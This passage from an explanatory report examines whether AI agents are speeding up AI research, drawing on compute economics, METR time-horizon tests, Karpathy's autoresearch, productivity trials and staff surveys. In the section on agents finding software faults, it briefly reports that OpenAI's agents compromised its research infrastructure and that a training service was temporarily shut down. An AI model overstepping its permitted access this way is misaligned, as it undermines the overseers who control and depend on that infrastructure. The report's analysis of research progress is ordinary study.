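The two sets of answers are compatible because CSET asked what was holding researchers back at the time, while Forethought asked what would hold them back if labour were suddenly plentiful. A lab can be short of people today and still run short of chips long before it has 900 times as many people.

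The researchers' guesses don't determine the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, because the estimate depends on the weight given to each. With equal weights, a 2-fold gain from 900 times the labour matches an elasticity of about 0.5, and a 20-fold gain matches one of about 0.93. But the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, also gives a 2-fold gain if labour has a weight of 10%. The researchers were also guessing the pace of progress, which may rise more slowly than research output. Their answers are still hard to reconcile with strong substitution between labour and compute.

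Five people is also a very small sample. Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario is artificial too, as one of the researchers said, because real AI systems will be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Ways around a shortage of compute

People who doubt that compute is a hard limit argue that researchers could get far more out of the chips they have, for example by running smaller experiments. If a lab can accurately predict the results of full-size runs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. At that size, writing the code already tends to cost more than running it, so cheap labour would allow many more experiments.

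Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change the elasticity. If labs have always been able to learn from runs a thousandth of the size, what they achieve already reflects that ability. For labour to replace compute, more or better researchers would have to keep shrinking the experiments a lab needs.

How far experiments can shrink depends on whether small results carry over to large models, and some don't. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that training with human feedback, which works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested the idea only on small models could have discarded it. The same researcher thought that carefully choosing the smallest informative size would solve part of the problem. The scaling ladder that Microsoft AI uses is a version of this, though it still needs some large runs.

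There is also some evidence that the most valuable improvements show up mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods reduce the compute needed for a small model by a factor of 1.5 a year, and for a frontier model by a factor of 2.5. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 8 for the small model and 98 for the frontier model. If this is right, a researcher who could run only small experiments would underestimate many of the best ideas and might miss some entirely.

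Choosing experiments better is another way to save compute. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments that each use the same amount of compute, and five lead to something useful. A team that could pick ten useful ones would double the lab's output with the same chips. If the lab could instead recognise and stop the 95 failures a quarter of the way through, the 100 experiments would need about 29% of the compute, and the lab could run about three and a half times as many.

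The interviewees disagreed about how much of this is realistic. One thought a lab would gain a lot by avoiding subtle mistakes, including flawless experiments that answer the wrong question. An AI system that had read the entire research literature might also think of experiments that no person would. Others replied that labs already put great effort into using their chips well, especially in large runs, and that past experiments are a limited guide to which new ones will work. Early results can also mislead, so a lab that stops every experiment that starts slowly will lose a few ideas that would have succeeded later.

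Some research needs little compute. Labs can make a trained model more useful with better instructions, or with software that lets it use tools and check its own work. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. One of Forethought's interviewees thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. Another suggested having most of the AI workers write training data, so that the next model could learn from the combined work of thousands of copies. Progress could therefore shift towards the kinds of research that abundant labour can advance, even if the supply of chips still limited the development of new ways to train large models from scratch.

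These savings may also run out. A lab that wastes two thirds of its compute can triple its useful experiments by ending the waste, but only once. One of the researchers expected quick gains from the easiest improvements, then smaller ones unless compute grew too. Another expected a change as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years. This researcher thought abundant labour would considerably speed up the exploratory work of looking for such a change.

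## Which parts of AI research can AI systems do?

As of late 2026, AI agents can write research code, run experiments and monitor training, sometimes for hours without help. Agents are language models that can run programs and use other tools to work through a task in many steps. They do best when a computer can check the result quickly. People still choose the research questions, interpret unclear results and decide what to scale up, though AI systems have begun to learn some of that judgement.

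### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to score, so a high score is weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's job. In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed tracking the whole job, task by task. It modeled the proposal on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks and that economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry closest to a frontier lab's researcher lists only 15 tasks, and one of them, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost anything an AI engineer does.

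The tasks on Epoch AI's list are much narrower. They cover deciding what to work on, designing research and systems, building code and datasets, running training and hardware, analysing results, and communicating. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might automate its parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

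Each task has a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

Repeating the ratings would show how much of the job AI has taken over, and which parts a new benchmark leaves out. For example, a model might be good at fine-tuning a small language model but unable to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. Labs could also ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, or sort their records of agent use in the same way.

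The ratings are Epoch AI's own and quite subjective. A simple count would also treat every task as equally important. If AI could do 57 tasks out of 60, the count would be 95%, but the other three might include choosing what to scale up. Some tasks may also disappear before AI learns to do them. For example, agents that share information directly may never need to write each other memos.

### From planning to analysis

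*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) uses the list to classify the output of OpenAI's agents. In January, the largest category was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

Measuring planning by the amount of text understates it, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up or release a system.

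At the design stage, agents can propose changes to an existing training program and test them, but someone usually first has to tell them what to improve and how to measure it.

Agents write a lot of code, though they still fail at some of the hardest kinds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Without help, they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

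The AI systems did better at checking training runs, succeeding 79% of the time. That rate is useful for small experiments, which a lab can repeat cheaply, but it is probably too low to leave a run costing tens of millions of dollars unattended.

Agents are also good at finding faults in a lab's own software. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. But people have to restrict what agents can access. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that training depended on.

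Agents can also analyze the results of an experiment when a single metric shows whether the experiment worked. People do more of the analysis when the measures conflict or the result could be a fluke. There is less evidence about communication, though agents now answer many of the technical questions that researchers used to ask colleagues.

OpenAI describes its current system as an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, more than half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Agents that need this much steering can still speed up a lab's work, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded about Anthropic.

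OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier that judged each task's outcome, and they exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research with unclear results is probably the hardest to delegate to agents, so their success rate across all research is likely lower.

### METR's tests of public models

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

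METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729 minutes. This means the model should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert a little over five hours, however long the model takes.

Part of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from its figures for how long tasks take humans. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and estimates a time when nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

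The growth rate is more reliable. METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the January set had few that the newest models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Measuring human times for more long tasks is expensive. If three experts each spend 200 hours on a task, METR must pay for 600 hours of skilled work to measure that one task.

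In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

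Two of the new tasks show this weakness. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is more relevant to AI research because designing evaluations is part of a lab's everyday work. However, METR's staff specialize in this work, and many human researchers might also fail to impress them.

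Real work seems to be harder for agents than METR's coding tasks. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, could do about half of METR's five-hour tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. At an 80% success rate, the METR horizons Naam estimated for comparable models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain some of the gap. Much of the rest could arise because real tasks often involve old code and instructions that leave out what every colleague already knows.

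### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project in which an agent improves the training of a language model by itself. A person writes a page of instructions on what to explore. The agent then reads and edits the training program, as Karpathy explains in *AutoResearch Explorer*. It can change the model's design, the optimizer or settings such as the size of each adjustment, but it can't change the data, install new software or alter the test that scores the result.

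After each edit, the program trains a model for exactly five minutes on one chip. The test measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte (lower is better). Because the score is per byte, it stays comparable even if the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

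Because of the time limit, an edit that helps the model learn more from each batch can still score worse if it makes each batch slower to process. adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that the agent is therefore optimising for one particular chip, and that its results may not carry over to another.

According to Fortune (2026), an agent that Karpathy ran for two days tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the time needed to train a larger but still fairly small model by about 11%, an average of about half a percent each. Few researchers would spend a weekend testing hundreds of ideas that might each save half a percent, but an agent can do so with little human effort.

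The agent decided 700 times what to try next, which is a modest kind of research judgement. It did not choose the problem or the measure of success, and it started from a working program that Karpathy had already built.

### Why a quick, reliable score makes work easier to automate

An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If a test can identify a successful attempt, the agent is useful despite its failures. Without such a test, the agent has to pick an attempt at random, and its chance of success is still one in five.

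The test has to be reliable as well as quick, especially when good ideas are rare. Suppose 20 of 700 changes help, and the test passes all 20 but also passes 5% of the other 680. The agent would then keep 34 useless changes along with the 20 good ones. Karpathy's trial on a larger model was therefore important, because the agent had not selected its changes to suit that model.

Quick scores also help developers train the agents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. As Newsroom America notes, this has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

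According to the summary *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an agent tested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on software projects with easily checked results. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, it made only as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a week. It had poor ideas, chose experiments badly and wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

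AI systems may be able to do some parts of a project but not others. Trying many values of a training setting is easy to automate because the score shows which value works best. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, another summary of Greenblatt's work, classes ablation studies as harder to automate. In these studies, researchers remove parts of a system to learn which ones matter, and deciding what to remove takes judgement.

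### Choosing problems, reading results and predicting scale

Before agents could do much of the work, AI researchers interviewed by Owen (2024) for *Automation of AI R&D* already thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Research ideas that look promising can fail when carried out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either another expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

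In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the proposals had rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. After researchers carried out the ideas, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas then scored higher on many measures. The sample was small and the language model is now well over a year out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how good today's models' ideas are. But it does show that ratings of untested ideas are a poor way to compare people with AI.

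Ambiguous results cause a different problem. Suppose a new optimizer beats the old one by 2%. The gain may be real, or it may come from luck or from more careful tuning of the new optimizer. An agent that keeps whatever scores best would accept the change in all three cases. An agent can run a fairer comparison, like the one in *Tune the Baseline First*, if a person asks for it. A lab can also require such a comparison before accepting any change, but rules like this catch only the mistakes that somebody has thought of.

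Judging which results will hold at larger scale is hard because the only conclusive test is a very expensive run. Autoresearch's improvements carried over to a somewhat larger model, but that model was still tiny by a frontier lab's standards. People find this hard too, as the disagreement over Muon showed. An AI system therefore wouldn't need to be very accurate to match human judgement, but it would have few examples to learn from.

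### Can AI systems learn research taste, or do without it?

Some of what researchers call taste is the ability to predict which idea will work, and a model can learn that from past results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human experts and a model could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better in experiments. For ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 other pairs and able to search for related papers was right 64.4% of the time.

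Across all subjects in the test, the trained system was correct about 77% of the time. Without the special training, other leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could search for the same papers. This suggests that the system's accuracy came from the training.

This is strong evidence against the claim that only people can have taste, but the task was narrow. Someone had already thought of both ideas, considered them worth testing and published the results. A researcher at a lab has to choose from a much longer list, including many ideas that would never reach a conference, and sometimes has to notice that something is missing from the list. The experts were also judging other people's ideas from short descriptions, and they might do better on projects they know well.

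A lab can also make up for an agent's poor taste in experiments by running more of them. In Karpathy's trial, one in 35 of the agent's experiments led to an improvement. If a good researcher's rate were one in five, the agent would need seven times as many experiments for each success.

| Cost of one experiment | Cost per success, one in five | Cost per success, one in 35 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5 | $35 |
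| $10,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| $10 million | $50 million | $350 million |

Better taste saves $30 per success in the cheapest case, less than the cost of a few minutes of a frontier researcher's time, and $300 million in the most expensive. Labs can therefore make up for weaker taste by running more experiments when each one is small, but a lab short of compute can't do this with large runs. The success rates are only illustrative, because Karpathy's agent was looking for small gains and a researcher might want a much larger one.

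Agents can also run many small experiments before a lab pays for a large one. If 34 of an agent's 35 ideas fail in five-minute runs, the lab needs to test only the remaining idea at the next larger size. Like Microsoft AI's scaling ladder, this works only if the results of small runs predict those of large ones.

Taste seems to be improving, though Greenblatt estimates that it is improving two to three times more slowly than agents' other abilities, according to *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents now produce records of thousands of small experiments, including the failures that papers rarely mention, and a lab could use them to train better judgement. These records would help less with the largest decisions, because even a leading lab completes only a few very large training runs a year.

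## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in 2024, and its research staff thought they got about four times as much done as they would without AI. Technical workers elsewhere estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. A true gain of 1.5 to 3 times seems most likely for researchers at a frontier lab, but no experiment has measured it.

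### Code, time, output and value

When a researcher starts using a coding agent, the amount of code they produce is easy to count, but long code can do the same job as short code. Time per task is a better measure because it compares how long the same work takes with and without AI. However, it leaves out the hours spent reading, planning, talking to colleagues and making sense of results. Total output reflects all of that work, but it can mislead if the extra work matters less than the old work. The value of the results is therefore the most useful measure, though it is the hardest to observe.

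Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. With an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one week what would otherwise take two.

A simple formula connects time per task with total output. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, making coding eight times as fast cuts those 20 hours to 2.5. The same week's work then takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other 20 hours of work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

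| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if eight times as fast | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10 |

The share of time used in the formula must come from the week before AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats the distinction between shares before and after AI as central. With AI, coding in the example takes only 2.5 of 22.5 hours, or 11%. Using 11% in the formula would wrongly suggest that AI had made the researcher only 1.1 times as fast.

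### When people change what they work on

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever AI has sped up. If the researcher still spends 20 hours a week on coding, they write eight times as much code and do the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 180 hours instead of 40, which looks like a 4.5-fold gain.

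The research is unlikely to be 4.5 times as valuable, though, because more code is worth less without more ideas and analysis. If coding and other work count equally and neither is much use alone, the square root of their product is a reasonable measure of value. By that measure, the week is worth 2.8 times as much. This is higher than the 1.8 from the formula because the researcher has moved towards the work that AI does well.

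METR (2026) shows in a note on task substitution that if people divide their time in the most valuable way, the gain in value always lies between the time saved on the old mix of work and the time saved on the new one.

People do not always divide their time well. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, the week's output has risen by a factor of 3.9. But if the website matters less than the four hours of research it displaced, the week's work is less valuable than it would have been.

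### METR's randomised trials

One way to avoid this problem is to choose the tasks before anyone knows whether they can use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran this way in the first half of 2025. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintain large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, lasting two hours on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

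The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. More than half had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. The finding that has lasted is that the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

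METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and an estimated 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both margins of error include no effect, and METR (2026) considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI helped.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join METR's study, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

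A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit. The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk doing important or daunting tasks without AI.

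Timing tasks also became difficult once developers could run several agents at once. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour may finish three tasks, but each task still takes an hour. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how much of their own time the task had taken.

METR thinks the true gain was larger than the gain in its raw data, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds an overall time saving of about 6% in the raw data, then tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions chosen to favour large gains, the estimate rises to about 20%. That is still small compared with the gains people report in surveys, although the trial used tools from 2025 and few of its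 participants were likely to be doing frontier AI research.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each person to either always or never use AI, but then even more people might refuse to join.

### Eight times as much code

The best-known figure from inside a lab comes from *When AI builds itself*, an article that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in June 2026. It reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (To merge code is to add it to the shared version that everyone uses.) Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.

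Favaro and Clark write that eight times is almost certainly more than the real gain in productivity. One of their examples shows why. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes are presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

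More code also means more to check. Favaro and Clark report that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now also has an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

Other companies seem to have similar trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept producing more, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than their output.

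### What would an eightfold rise imply?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the code figure is informative despite these problems, because if people choose sensibly how to spend their time, the amount of code they write is some evidence of how much the code helps them. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve.

The simplest version of the argument is

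U = M^β

where U is labour uplift, M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, with coding and other work as the two inputs in place of researchers and computing power.

Nobody knows how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which is the obvious weakness of the calculation. Kwa therefore repeats it with different elasticities of substitution between code and other work, and the result hardly changes.

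| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use by itself, so researchers would spend less time coding as coding got faster. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become 23 times faster, and a speedup that large would free many hours for other work. At an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend most of their week coding, so a much smaller speedup would produce the same increase in code. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

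In Kwa's model, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work could not be zero. At zero, researchers would need the two in fixed proportions, so if AI helped only with code, they could at most double the amount of code they wrote. The rows agree closely partly by luck, because the elasticity matters least when code output rises by about 7.4 times.

The answer is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median guess of the people he asked. At 30%, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

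AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would have serious consequences. When Kwa accounts for this, his estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 under the assumptions he finds plausible.

#### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

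Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the company's code output was 2.5 times its old level. It then more than tripled in six months, and it seems unlikely that AI code became three times as wordy in that time. But Kwa concedes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, so it could grow longer without anyone noticing.

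Another objection is that much of the extra code barely matters. Kwa has seen colleagues build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the links between the tasks in a project. People may also write code because it has become fun or because their employer encourages them to use AI, whereas the model assumes they do it because it is the best use of their time.

Nate Rush, one of the leaders of METR's 2025 trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of the rest has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. The company-wide count may also include a lot of code for products, which does little for research.

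The simplest estimate, 2.8, could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise to 3.2. After weighing all this, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5.

An uplift that high could produce a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had not come close to doubling the overall pace of its research. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that progress depends on labour raised to the power of 0.55, with computing power making up the rest. Under that rule, 2.8 times the labour speeds up research by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5 times.

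### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic has also asked its staff directly. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. The surveys in the system cards for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. (A system card is the document that describes a model's abilities and risks.)

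Anthropic asked people to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. But METR suspects that survey respondents instead think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would raise their estimates.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gains on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

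The lower figures may still be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers were in the 2025 trial, gave the smallest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have stronger views about AI than those who did not.

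As a rough check, respondents were also asked how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI tools for that month. The median answer was 29%. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because most of the benefit goes to the employer and the answers varied enormously.

OpenAI's September 2026 figures cover how much its agents produce and at which stages of research. They show growing use, but they can't be used to calculate how much faster the people directing those agents work.

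#### A survey used to rule out danger

Staff opinions matter more when a company uses them to decide whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

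METR's critical *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, and a 40% chance is far too high to call the risk very low.

Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers suggested low risk, and METR thought this could bias the results. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening line, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. METR also found that Anthropic had counted as a no one employee who had never directly answered the question.

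METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. These included its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher.

Surveys can therefore err in either direction. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, whereas the wording of Anthropic's risk survey could have led respondents to understate what the model could do. METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities. For productivity, it suggests asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Anthropic's internal records contain more direct evidence, and METR used some of them in its November 2026 assessment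 of the company.

### Seven hours a week

Scientists in other fields report much smaller gains than Anthropic's staff. A September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*) included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

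Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. That may be too high for the typical scientist, because the average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers also recruited participants through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users.

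Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for that, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left. Usage records from OpenAI also show that scientists supervise the AI a good deal. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they follow up on its output after about a third of requests. More than half of their scientific messages concerned reading and writing, which are only part of the work of making a discovery.

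### Why saved hours may not become findings

About 44% of the scientists in the Google study said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or collecting data. They now come up with ideas faster than they can test them, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Suppose a biology lab can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in five turns out to be right. If AI doubles the number of plausible hypotheses to 20 a month, the lab still makes two findings and adds ten untested hypotheses to its backlog each month. The extra ideas help only if the lab gets better at choosing among them. If picking the best ten of the 20 raised the success rate to one in four, the lab would make five findings every two months instead of four.

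AI may also affect which questions researchers choose. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), most of the scientists said AI had made research in their field more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. A scientist who gains seven hours a week could spend them finishing more small, predictable studies without discovering anything important.

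AI research should turn saved time into results more easily than biology does, because its experiments mostly run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble that such fields can run the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas on computers but still need computing power and good data. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic already has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Computing power can limit a single researcher in the same way. Suppose a researcher can prepare four experiments a week and has enough chips to run five. With AI, they work twice as fast and prepare eight, but they can still run only five. The number of results rises by only a quarter, and three experiments a week join the queue.

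## Has AI already sped up progress at a frontier lab?

AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the speedup. No other lab has allowed outsiders to publish such a detailed study of its pace. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and the figures it allowed METR to publish are also compatible with a considerably smaller speedup.

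### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

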